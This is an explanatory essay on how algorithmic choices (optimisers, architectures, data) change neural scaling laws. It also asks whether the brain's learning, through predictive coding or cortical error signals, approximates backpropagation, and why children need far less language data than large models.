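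If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero, so the gain is the same at every budget. Because the exponents are small, a modest difference in loss then corresponds to a large reduction in the computation needed. With α = 0.1, a method that lowers the reducible loss by 7 per cent does as much as doubling the computation.

If the exponents differ, the gain changes with the budget. Suppose an old and a new learner have the same reducible loss at some starting budget, but the old learner's exponent is 0.10 and the new learner's is 0.11. After a tenfold increase in the old learner's computation, the new learner's gain is 1.23, which is easy to miss in a noisy experiment. After a millionfold increase, it is 3.5. Researchers running small experiments can therefore measure a shift quite well and still overlook a tilt that matters more at large budgets.

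A more detailed formula separates the model's size from the amount of text:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Researchers call this formula the Chinchilla law, after a 2022 DeepMind language model. Training takes about 6ND operations, and the Chinchilla team found that a fixed compute budget gives the lowest loss with about 20 tokens per parameter.

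### How much faster newer optimisers are

Developers of new optimisers often report that theirs train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this advantage to badly tuned baselines. In a widely copied recipe for a 100-million-parameter model, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast.

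Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained at one to eight times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. In six small experiments, they changed one setting at a time and kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no further change did. On larger models they retuned only the settings whose best values had changed with scale, and for the largest they predicted those values from a fitted formula. They measured each optimiser's speed-up by working out how much data AdamW would have needed to reach the same final loss.

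No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest were Muon and other matrix methods, such as SOAP. Their speedup over AdamW was largest in the smallest models and fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, after 193 billion tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15 on ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 66.98. Extrapolating from 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter.

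The speed-up also grew with the amount of text per parameter. Muon did best up to four times Chinchilla's ratio, but SOAP and another matrix method, Kron, overtook it at eight times. A single speed-up figure for an optimiser therefore leaves out at least two trends, one with model size and one with data.

Muon has kept an advantage in much larger models. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model, which uses about 8 billion parameters for each token, on a trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW even though its batches were twice as large, which usually makes each token less useful. The model trained with Muon averaged higher than the AdamW model on coding tests (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

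This result does not directly contradict the prediction for 7 billion parameters. NVIDIA's model saw about 125 tokens per active parameter, and its batches were far larger than those in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Khona and colleagues also set the learning rates by matching the typical size of the updates, which is quicker but less thorough than tuning each optimiser separately. Only the Muon run began with small batches and enlarged them during training. The experiment shows that Muon can work well at scale, but reveals little about whether its advantage was growing or shrinking.

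ADANA, an optimiser introduced by Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, performs better relative to AdamW as models grow. AdamW with its usual settings averages the gradient over about the last ten steps throughout training, while ADANA averages over more steps as training continues. With its standard setting, ADANA averages over about the last 1,000 steps at step 8,000 and about the last 10,000 at step 80,000. Noise builds up in such a long average, so ADANA also limits how strongly the average affects each update.

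On models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters, a tuned AdamW needed up to 40 per cent more computation than ADANA to reach the same loss, and the gap persisted or widened as the models grew. Muon's advantage shrank in the same experiments. ADANA's advantage also shrank when Ferbach and colleagues let the weight on its long average reach about 10 after 10,000 steps instead of about 4. Whether an optimiser's gain grows or fades can therefore depend on one number in its formula. However, the experiments used batches of only about 65,000 tokens, and the study of larger batches was preliminary.

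### Whether an optimiser changes the exponent

A direct way to look for a tilt is to fit a separate scaling law to each optimiser and compare the exponents. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) did this with more than 250 training runs on models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The fitted exponent for model size was 0.49 for AdamW and 0.34 for Scion, a relative of Muon. But the fits were too unstable for these exponents to mean much. AdamW's coefficient A was 4,966 with a standard deviation of 4,612, and leaving out a single run could change it greatly.

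A higher exponent and a higher coefficient nearly cancel over a narrow range of sizes. Between 50 million and 1.5 billion parameters, raising α from 0.40 to 0.42 and A by 47 per cent changes the term A/N^α by no more than 4 per cent. At a trillion parameters, the same adjustment changes it by about 15 per cent. It is therefore hard to tell from experiments at the smaller sizes which version is right, although the difference matters for forecasts of much larger models.

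Volkova and colleagues therefore gave all the optimisers AdamW's exponents and fitted only two multipliers for each:

L = A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β + E

Training with an optimiser whose data multiplier ρ_D is 2 works as well as training with AdamW on twice as much text. The model-size multiplier ρ_N stayed between 0.95 and 1.02, so nearly all the differences were in ρ_D. The two sets of models, one following the OLMo-2 design and the other the Llama design, were trained on different text.

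| Optimiser | Data multiplier, OLMo-2 design | Data multiplier, Llama design |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shampoo | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| Muon | 2.08 | 1.41 |
| Scion | 1.99 | 1.73 |
| SOAP | 2.57 | 1.75 |

With shared exponents, predictions for the 1.5-billion-parameter models from smaller runs had less than half the error of predictions from separate fits. That is a good reason to use the shared formula, but not evidence that the true exponents are equal, because Volkova and colleagues built equality into the formula. Their own mathematical analysis gives unequal exponents for a simple bowl-shaped loss, where an accelerated form of gradient descent has a larger exponent than the ordinary form. They reconcile this with the shared formula by assuming that a suitable transformation connects the loss in the theory to the loss of a language model.

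The multipliers also show that an optimiser's advantage depends on more than the optimiser, since Muon's multiplier fell from 2.08 to 1.41 when the architecture and text changed. Several of the multipliers are well above 1.4, the maximum Wen and colleagues found. Tuning may explain part of the difference, since Volkova and colleagues retuned only the learning rate at every size and chose the other settings on their smallest model.

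Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found a clear difference in slope between optimisers in a much simpler system. They used networks with one hidden layer of 25 to 5,000 units and trained only the output weights, leaving the hidden layer random, which turns training into a linear regression. The inputs varied much more in some directions than in others, in a pattern that Ramani and Jain consider similar to that of natural language. The loss scaled as the number of units to the power −0.12 under gradient descent and −0.31 under the natural gradient, a method that corrects for these differences in variation. The exponent was also −0.31 under a stand-in for Muon.

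Gradient descent learns quickly along directions in which the inputs vary a lot and slowly along the others. In this system the tenth direction has about a hundredth of the variance of the main one, and the hundredth has about a ten-thousandth. After Ramani and Jain's 2,000 steps, almost no error remains along the tenth direction, but about 74 per cent remains along the hundredth. A larger network can represent more of these weak directions, but 2,000 steps are too few for gradient descent to learn them, so the extra units are partly wasted. When the inputs varied more evenly, the exponents were much closer, at 0.30 and 0.35.

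The tilt depends heavily on the time limit. With 5,000 units, gradient descent's loss was still about 86 per cent above the best possible. This kind of linear regression has one best solution, which gradient descent would eventually reach, just as it reached the same line as the closed formula in the first section. All the convergent rules would then have the same exponent. The effect isn't an artefact, because real training also stops early. However, developers normally give larger models more steps, whereas Ramani and Jain gave every size 2,000. Ramani and Jain think the tilt may fade in large networks, which learn their own features and may even out the directions without help from the optimiser.

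*Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) measures two easily confused exponents. One describes how the loss falls during a single training run. The other describes how the lowest achievable loss falls as the amount of data grows, with the learning rate and batch size chosen to suit each amount. Both were measured in a model of a chatbot's last layer, which turns 32 inputs into probabilities for 128 classes, with a fixed network supplying the correct class.

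The loss in this system has a confidence part and a direction part. The confidence part shrinks as the weights grow, because larger weights give the correct class a probability closer to 1. The direction part comes from weights that point slightly the wrong way. Over a single run, each part fell as a power of the number of steps. The confidence part fell with an exponent of 0.35 under plain SGD and 0.48 under Adam, and the direction part with exponents of 0.33 and 0.08. Adam therefore reduces the confidence part faster but the direction part much more slowly, and no single exponent describes its training curve.

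Tuning removes this difference. Let r and t be the exponents of the confidence and direction parts. With learning rate η and D examples, Lee and colleagues' approximate analysis gives

confidence part ∝ (ηD)^(−r)

direction part ∝ η^(2r) D^(−t)

A higher learning rate makes the weights grow faster but adds noise to their direction. The sum is smallest when the two parts stay in a fixed proportion, which requires η^(3r) to grow like D^(t−r). Substituting this into either part gives

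best loss ∝ D^(−(2r + t)/3)

The analysis also predicts that 2r + t = 1 for any optimiser it covers, so the best loss falls as D^(−1/3). The measured exponent was 0.341 for both SGD and Adam. Lee and colleagues tested seven optimisers, and six had exponents within 2.5 per cent of one third. The seventh, which uses only the signs of the gradient, came that close only when they also tuned its batch size.

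The optimisers share only the exponent, and their coefficients still differ. The result also comes from a single layer trained without weight decay on unambiguously labelled examples, which is very different from a language model. Even so, it suggests why the evidence on exponents looks contradictory. Under the map definition, a procedure that chooses a learning rate for each dataset is a different learner from one that uses the same rate for all of them, and the two can have different exponents even with the same update rule.

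### The transformer's growing advantage

Before transformers, the leading language models used the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network from the 1990s. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on the same web text and fitted a scaling law to each, with the irreducible loss set at 1.9. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to bring the reducible loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer.

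Other changes had almost no effect on the slope. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by undoing four later improvements, in its activation function, normalisation, treatment of word positions and learning-rate schedule, and its exponent was 0.089. Replacing AdamW with SGD in the modern transformer also gave a nearly parallel line. In a small model, SGD needed 1.67 times as much computation as AdamW, and this factor showed little sign of changing with scale. On this evidence, the change of architecture altered the curve's slope, while the change of optimiser shifted the curve with little effect on its slope.

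The models had only 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and the comparison may have been unfair to the LSTM. Its gradients reached back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could use 128. Gundlach and colleagues found very little published guidance on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, and they accept that better settings could change the slope. They did tune the learning rate separately for each architecture and check that a two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version.

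Training was less stable with SGD than with AdamW, and Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale a transformer trained with SGD on batches of more than 128 sequences. The parallel lines therefore describe SGD under conditions that suit it. An optimiser that fails with large batches is a poor substitute for AdamW in a large training run, whatever its scaling exponent.

### Dividing up past progress

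Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for a given language-modelling performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues added up the individual improvements at small scale, including published estimates for those they could not test, and found a factor of less than 100. When they extended their fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical large training budget in 2023, the factor rose to 3,360.

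| Source of the gain | Factor at the 2023 budget | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division of the budget between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other improvements counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The middle row reflects the switch to the Chinchilla rule from an earlier one that favoured larger models and less text. The benefit of this switch also grows at large budgets, so changes whose value depends on scale account for 88 per cent of the total. The last row includes a factor of about 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token uses only part of the network.

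These figures extrapolate to a budget more than 100,000 times larger than that of most of the experiments. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25 per cent smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would lie between 485 and 35,860. The transformer and the division of the budget account for most of the gain throughout that range, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. The reconstruction also leaves a 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and 22,000, which better data, better tokenisers or errors in the exponents could explain.

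Improvements made together can yield less than the product of their individual gains. From tests that undid one improvement at a time, Gundlach and colleagues expected the modern transformer to beat the retro one by 3.55 times, but the actual gain was 1.33 times. For the whole change from the LSTM, the product of the individual gains was 21.7 and the actual gain was 7.9. A component looks more important than it is when it is tested inside a design built around it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T.

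When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a growing budget. Its compute-equivalent gain rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at 2 when measured against an ordinary transformer. Larger budgets alone can therefore produce a rapid rise in measured algorithmic efficiency.

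### Better data against better recipes

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed, so their experiments cannot measure how much progress came from data. In September 2026, another group tested this by combining seven model recipes with seven public text collections, with one recipe and one collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and included the architecture, optimiser, starting weights and training settings. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, a set of good pages that trained classifiers selected from a much larger collection.

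Loss is not useful for comparing training datasets, because some text is easier to predict than other text, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as multiplying the computation by 12.0, and changing the recipe improved them as much as multiplying it by 3.7.

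They also tested whether better data and better recipes help independently. Across all 49 combinations at a slightly smaller budget, giving each recipe and each text collection a fixed number of points accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in scores. The rest comes from interactions and noise, which can't be separated with only one run per combination. This is fairly strong evidence that a better text collection would have helped most of these models, whichever recipe they used.

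But the savings in computation are not independent, even though the scores are additive. If they were independent, the two gains would multiply to about 44. The joint gain from replacing the 2019 recipe and text with the 2025 ones was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Scores need not rise linearly with the logarithm of computation, so improvements that add up in points can overlap when converted into computation saved. Individual changes to the transformer gave a similar result.

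The advantage of data may also be smaller in large models. A small model has little capacity, so it gains a lot from clean text, while a large one can train on poorer text without much harm. Strict filtering can even hurt a large model, because it leaves so little text that training has to repeat it many times. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier comparison at 10²⁰ to 10²² operations in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another. However, the researchers who made that comparison reported a tenfold gain for their own new collection.

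Models trained on the Pile, a collection with many scientific papers, legal opinions and programs, did worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the test questions used ordinary English prose. A coding test could have reversed that order. The researchers tuned only the learning rate carefully and left out synthetic data, newly collected sources and tokeniser improvements.

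The figure for recipes also misses the value of many changes since 2019 that were meant to make large training runs possible, by preventing sudden failures or reducing the memory a model needs. These changes save little or nothing at 10¹⁹ operations, but some larger models could not have been trained without them. As with the LSTM and the transformer, an experiment at one small budget is a poor measure of a change that helps only at scale.

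The benefit of data selection might also grow with the training budget. Gundlach and colleagues mention a 2022 result by Sorscher and colleagues in which discarding examples in the right way made error fall exponentially with the amount of data, faster than any power law. If ordinary filtering had even a weak effect of this kind, a fixed multiplier such as 12.0 would understate its value at larger budgets.

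### Learners that share their exponents

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that today's language models all have the same exponents. They borrow the idea of a universality class from physics, where very different materials can follow the same power laws near a change of state. On their hypothesis, changing the details of the architecture or data within a class changes only the coefficients. The scaling law for the current class is

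L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, m is the width of the network and ℓ is the number of layers. L₀ is the irreducible loss. Liu and Gore give a separate reason for each exponent:

- **Time.** When softmax makes one word much likelier than the rest, the gradient shrinks as the prediction improves, and the loss falls with the cube root of training time.
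- **Width.** A model represents far more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. The resulting error is inversely proportional to the width.
- **Depth.** Most layers make similar small corrections with partly independent errors. Averaging ℓ independent errors reduces their mean square in proportion to 1/ℓ.

Together these give an exponent for total computation. A model of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, the number of parameters N grows as the cube of the width, so the loss from limited size falls as N^(−1/3). Most pretraining uses each token once, so the number of tokens D is roughly proportional to training time, and the loss from limited data also falls as D^(−1/3). With computation C split optimally, N and D both grow as the square root of C, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), or about 11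 per cent for each doubling of computation.

The formula fits several published families of models. Liu and Gore let the time exponent vary for four Pythia models and got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The data exponent in the Chinchilla law was 0.28 in the original paper and 0.37 in a later re-analysis, on either side of one third. The evidence for width and depth is weaker because the Pythia models cover a limited range of sizes. Lee and colleagues' result for seven optimisers also fits the hypothesis, but it is not independent support, because Liu and Gore co-wrote that paper and it builds on the same softmax mechanism.

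A more common view is that the exponents come from the data. Suppose the kth most common skill in a body of text has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+a), and a model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned n skills, the total frequency of the remaining ones is roughly proportional to 1/n^a. The loss then follows a power law whose exponent depends on the text, so a different kind of text would change the exponent. One theory of this type, which uses the statistics of language, predicts a data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19. Liu and Gore suggest that both views may be right at different stages of training. The statistics of the data would matter more early on, when predictions are vague, and the softmax mechanism would dominate later, as predictions become sharp.

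The measured exponents for total computation are harder to reconcile with a single value. Liu and Gore's hypothesis gives 1/6, or about 0.167. The Chinchilla team found 0.154, but Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093 for their transformer, and another careful study found 0.092 to 0.106. The Chinchilla team used different text and a different tokeniser, but under the hypothesis these should affect only the coefficients. Liu and Gore can answer that their formula holds only for large, well-trained models. They excluded Pythia models with fewer than 410 million parameters from their fits for width and depth, and the largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million.

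That answer also limits what the LSTM comparison can show. A one-layer LSTM may belong to another class, since the argument about depth assumes a stack of similar layers. Or its curve may become parallel to the transformer's at sizes not tested in that experiment. The gain would then stop growing, and the estimate of 352 for 2023 would be too high. Training LSTMs with hundreds of millions of parameters, tuned as carefully as transformers now are, could distinguish these possibilities.

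## Whether the brain's learning counts as the same algorithm

Nobody yet knows the brain's update rule, but many researchers suspect that it approximates gradient descent, the rule used to train chatbots. If they are right and update rules individuate learning algorithms, a child and a chatbot would be running the same algorithm, even though the child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words.

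### Why backpropagation is hard for neurons

Gradient descent requires knowing how much each connection contributed to an error. In artificial networks, backpropagation calculates this by finding the errors at the output and passing them back through the network layer by layer.

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, give the example of a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose a visual neuron with an activity of 1 drives a hidden neuron, which drives a sound neuron and a smell neuron, and all three connections have a strength of 1. The network then predicts 1 for both sound and smell. The correct values are 0 and 1, so the errors (correct value minus prediction) are −1 and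 0. Apart from the learning rate, each connection changes by

error at the receiving neuron × activity of the sending neuron

This gives −1 for the sound connection and 0 for the smell connection. The hidden neuron has no correct value to compare against, so backpropagation calculates its error by multiplying each output error by the strength of the connection that led to it and adding the results, which gives −1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = −1.

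That multiplication is the main difficulty. Rosenbaum (2021) explains in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* that biological synapses seem to change mostly according to activity near them, but here the change to the first synapse depends on the strength of synapses further on. Feedback connections could carry the errors backwards, but their strengths would have to match those of the forward connections. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) list other problems in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*. For example, backpropagation predicts in one phase and learns in another, so it has to store the activity in between. Its errors can also be negative, but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate.

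Many neuroscientists also doubted that individual neurons receive their own error signals. Dopamine reaches large groups of cells at once. Mark Harnett, whose laboratory studies this question, told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from such a shared signal works but is inefficient. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained six mice to rotate a pattern on a screen using the activity of eight to ten neurons. Activity in one group of these neurons turned the pattern towards a rewarded angle and activity in the other turned it away, so the experimenters knew whether each neuron needed to become more or less active.

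The signals arriving at the neurons' dendrites, the branches that receive input, were relatively strong in the first group and weak in the second when the error was falling, and the reverse when it was rising. Mice did not learn the task when the experimenters suppressed these signals. These results are good evidence that the cortex can send different instructions to different neurons, but many learning rules besides backpropagation do that. The signals also tracked how fast the error was changing, whereas classical backpropagation sends the error itself. Francioni and colleagues have not established whether the signals directly change synapses or only affect activity from moment to moment.

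### Predictive coding

Predictive coding is a theory of the cortex that avoids sending errors across many layers. Each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the only error needed to update a connection is the prediction error at its own end. To learn, the network holds its input and output at the observed values and lets the hidden activity settle to values that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. The connections change only after the activity settles, again by the receiving neuron's error times the sending neuron's activity.

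Let h be the activity of the hidden neuron in the bear's network. The prediction errors are h − 1 at the hidden neuron, 0 − h for sound and 1 − h for smell. The sum of their squares is smallest at h = 2/3, which gives errors of −1/3, −2/3 and 1/3.

| Method | Hidden activity used in learning | Change: sight to hidden | Change: hidden to sound | Change: hidden to smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
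| Predictive coding | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| Predictive coding with fixed predictions | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Plain predictive coding therefore uses a different update. The version in the last row keeps the predictions at the values they had before the correct answer arrived. The output errors then stay at −1 and 0, and the hidden error settles at −1, as in backpropagation. Rosenbaum proves that this version gives the exact gradient after as many rounds of settling as the network has layers, if each round uses a step size of 1. But at that setting it is backpropagation with redundant steps, so Rosenbaum questions whether it is any more biologically plausible than backpropagation. *Predictive Coding* (2022) describes another way to agree closely with backpropagation, by keeping the output error so small that activity hardly moves while it settles.

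How closely predictive coding matches backpropagation also depends on the shape of the network. In *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) analysed plain predictive coding in linear networks, where settling has the same effect as dividing the ordinary loss by a number that depends on the weights. With one hidden layer, that number is 1 plus the sum of the squared output weights. As the network gets wider, with its weights scaled so that training stays stable and the features still change, each hidden neuron has less influence on the output. The number then approaches 1, and the updates converge to those of backpropagation.

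For networks with shortcut connections between layers, the relative difference between predictive coding and backpropagation shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width. The two also agreed closely at large widths in experiments with nonlinear networks, including transformers. Whether they count as different update rules in practice can therefore depend on the architecture.

### Prospective configuration

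Song and colleagues argue that predictive coding is useful because hidden activity shifts before the connections change. Under this principle, which they call prospective configuration, activity first settles into a pattern close to the one the network should produce after learning, and the connections then change to make that pattern last. Researchers who wanted predictive coding to match backpropagation had tried to suppress the shift.

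In the bear example, predictive coding better preserves the expectation of smell. Backpropagation weakens the connection from sight to the hidden neuron, which the sound and smell predictions share, and does nothing to compensate for the effect on smell. Predictive coding strengthens the smell connection at the same time. If one update lowers the expected sound from 1 to 0.81, the expected smell falls to 0.90 with backpropagation but only to 0.97 with predictive coding.

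Song and colleagues tested this on standard machine-learning tasks, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. In one test, networks alternated between learning five kinds of clothing and five others. Those trained with predictive coding forgot less of the previous set and relearned faster than those trained with backpropagation. Predictive coding also learned faster in a 15-layer network, did better when training examples were scarce, and had an especially large advantage when the meanings of some outputs kept changing. Backpropagation depended more on averaging over many examples before each update, which animals have little opportunity to do.

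These advantages may not extend to large networks, because they come from the same difference in updates that Innocenti and colleagues found to vanish in wide ones. Settling also takes a lot of computation on ordinary chips, and results vary between implementations. Rosenbaum's plain version matched backpropagation on handwritten digits but failed to train a six-layer network on small photographs. Song and colleagues trained convolutional networks on the same photographs and found an advantage.

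Their evidence from human behaviour concerns learning about things that are not present. In one experiment, people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it one way when the background was blue and the other way when it was red. After a period without forces, one test trial combined the red background with the push that people had learned to expect with blue. The trial changed how they later moved against a blue background, although it had not shown them one. A small predictive coding network reproduced the effect because the familiar push reactivated the hidden neuron for "blue", and that neuron's connections then changed. In the matching backpropagation network, the neuron stayed inactive and its connections did not change.

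Larger networks showed the same contrast. But the backpropagation networks were feedforward, so their activity could not change in response to feedback until their weights did. A recurrent network trained by backpropagation might infer the hidden context through its activity, much as a language model learns from examples in its input. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people infer a context before learning about it than it is for any particular rule for changing synapses.

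### O'Reilly's account of the cortex

O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, reaches the opposite conclusion about backpropagation. No other method has trained such powerful networks, O'Reilly argues, so the cortex probably approximates it. The proposed mechanism represents an error as a change in activity over time, in a cycle that lasts about a fifth of a second:

1. Many higher areas of the cortex send ordinary inputs to the pulvinar, part of the thalamus deep in the brain. The resulting activity there is a prediction of what will happen next.
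2. A few very strong inputs from lower areas then fire in a burst and impose the actual outcome on the same pulvinar neurons.
3. The pulvinar sends its activity back to the cortex throughout, and two-way connections spread the change from prediction to outcome. For each neuron, the difference between the two phases approximates its backpropagation error.
4. Synapses strengthen if activity rose between the phases and weaken if it fell. Two enzymes, CaMKII and DAPK1, respond to the same calcium signal and push the synapse in opposite directions. If CaMKII responds faster, the balance between them reflects the change in activity.

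Jang and colleagues tested the last step in a 2026 experiment that O'Reilly describes. They stimulated pairs of connected neurons outside the body for 200 milliseconds at a time, ten times. Raising the rate from 25 to 50 pulses a second halfway through strengthened the synapse, and lowering it from 50 to 25 weakened it. A constant rate of 25 or 50 had no net effect. The common view that synapses strengthen when both neurons are highly active does not easily explain these results, because the constant rate of 50 involved the most activity. However, the experiment did not test whether the pulvinar supplies suitable predictions and outcomes, or whether the resulting changes across a whole cortex come close to a gradient.

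The two sides also disagree about whether the brain has separate error neurons, which many versions of predictive coding require. O'Reilly cites reviews that found no significant evidence for such a strict separation. Max and colleagues point to cells in the upper layers of the cortex that respond to mismatches between expected and actual stimuli, and built a working model with separate error cells. Their networks trained well even when the updates differed from backpropagation's by up to 90 degrees, so "approximates backpropagation" can cover rules that make very different changes.

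The argument from engineering success also has a weakness, because success depends on the hardware. Digital chips suit backpropagation and make settling slow, but Song and colleagues note that analogue hardware could make settling very fast. A method that performs worse than backpropagation on today's chips might still work well in a brain.

### Words heard and tokens read

In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimates that language models receive four or five orders of magnitude more language than children do. The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. Frank's 2024 code for a figure of this comparison uses a lower bound of 100,000 words heard a month. Its upper bound is a million words a month, plus 250,000 words read each week after the age of five. *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*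 (2018) gives about 6.5 million words a year for a typical working-class American child, which falls between these bounds. The larger version of the Chinese language model *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

| Learner | Amount of language | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's total as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Person aged 20, lower bound | 24 million words | About 1.4 million |
| Person aged 20, upper bound | 435 million words | About 76,000 |
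| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens | 1 |

These multiples are slightly too high because a word often takes more than one token. More importantly, the model learned about far more subjects than a 20-year-old has studied, and its developers had little reason to limit how much text they used.

The annual BabyLM contest is a fairer test of how well language models learn from little data. Its standard tracks allow less than 100 million or 10 million words, according to Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) adds that entrants may train on the text ten times and use unlimited computation. According to *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* (2025), the best models trained on roughly as many words as a child hears come close to human competence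 in grammar. But *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* (2024) reports that even the strongest BabyLM entries could not produce and understand basic questions, which children can do by the age of two. The gap in data efficiency is therefore much smaller for grammar than for using language.

### Explanations for the gap

A better update rule could account for part of the gap. In the language-model experiments described earlier, though, switching from AdamW to the best optimiser helped only about as much as training on 2.6 times as much text. Those optimisers were all forms of gradient descent, so a rule like prospective configuration could do better, but Song and colleagues did not test it on language.

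Architecture can have much larger effects. On one task described earlier, the advantage of convolutional networks over fully connected ones grew with the square of the number of inputs, so with a thousand inputs it could be as large as the gap between people and language models. That result depended on an architecture that suited the task unusually well, and researchers have not found one that helps as much with language.

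Evolution may also give children a head start. Frank mentions the concepts children already have when they begin to learn language, and *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* (2025) mentions innate biases such as a tendency to detect hierarchical structure. If evolution is like pretraining, as Buckman suggests, then a count of the words a child hears leaves out what the child's ancestors learned. But evolution cannot have supplied English vocabulary or the rules of a recent game, so children still have to learn those quickly.

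Children's data may also be richer. Children see and touch what people talk about, and they can ask questions and get answers. They also produce language themselves, which "The Missing Half" argues the usual counts overlook. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) tested whether the words alone are unusually good training data. They trained small language models on transcripts from head-mounted cameras that children in 20 English-speaking families wore between 6 and 36 months of age. Trained on all 2.8 million tokens, a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 chose the grammatical sentence 67 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. On questions of basic world knowledge, it did no better than guessing.

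The transcripts covered only part of what each child heard and nothing the child saw, so these results leave open how much sight and interaction help. They do show that training a transformer on the kind of speech children hear is not enough to make it learn like a child.

### Evolved training signals

In an essay for Asterisk, the neuroscience researcher Adam Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules, but that training signals remain "deeply underexplored". He builds on a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, that divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex, starts with little useful knowledge and learns throughout life. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly genetically fixed and supplies the signals that train the learning system.

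Rewards for survival and reproduction alone would come too late to teach a young animal anything. According to Marblestone, evolution instead built in many intermediate rewards, for things such as warmth, play and social contact. A 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman shows how simple signals can lead to complex learning. In the model, an infant starts with an innate detector for objects that make other objects move, and this labels hands. People usually look towards what their hands are doing, so an infant that can also detect faces can learn where others are looking. It can then pay attention to the same things as its carers, which helps it imitate them.

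Learned concepts raise a problem for this theory. A person can feel ashamed in front of an admired colleague, but genes cannot specify which neurons will represent "colleague". Byrnes proposes that some circuits learn to predict the steering system's reactions from activity in the learning system. Laughter, for instance, may begin as an innate response to mild danger in a safe setting, such as tickling. A circuit that learns to predict this response could later react to a joke.

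Marblestone cites a 2023 study of mice in which a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if most of the species-specific instructions that evolved were located there, but these regions also control the body, which could itself require many cell types. Young songbirds provide more direct evidence. Some of their dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird, and these error signals weaken when the bird sings to a mate. The reward therefore depends on a remembered song and the social setting, and no single sensation could supply it. Marblestone accepts that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated.

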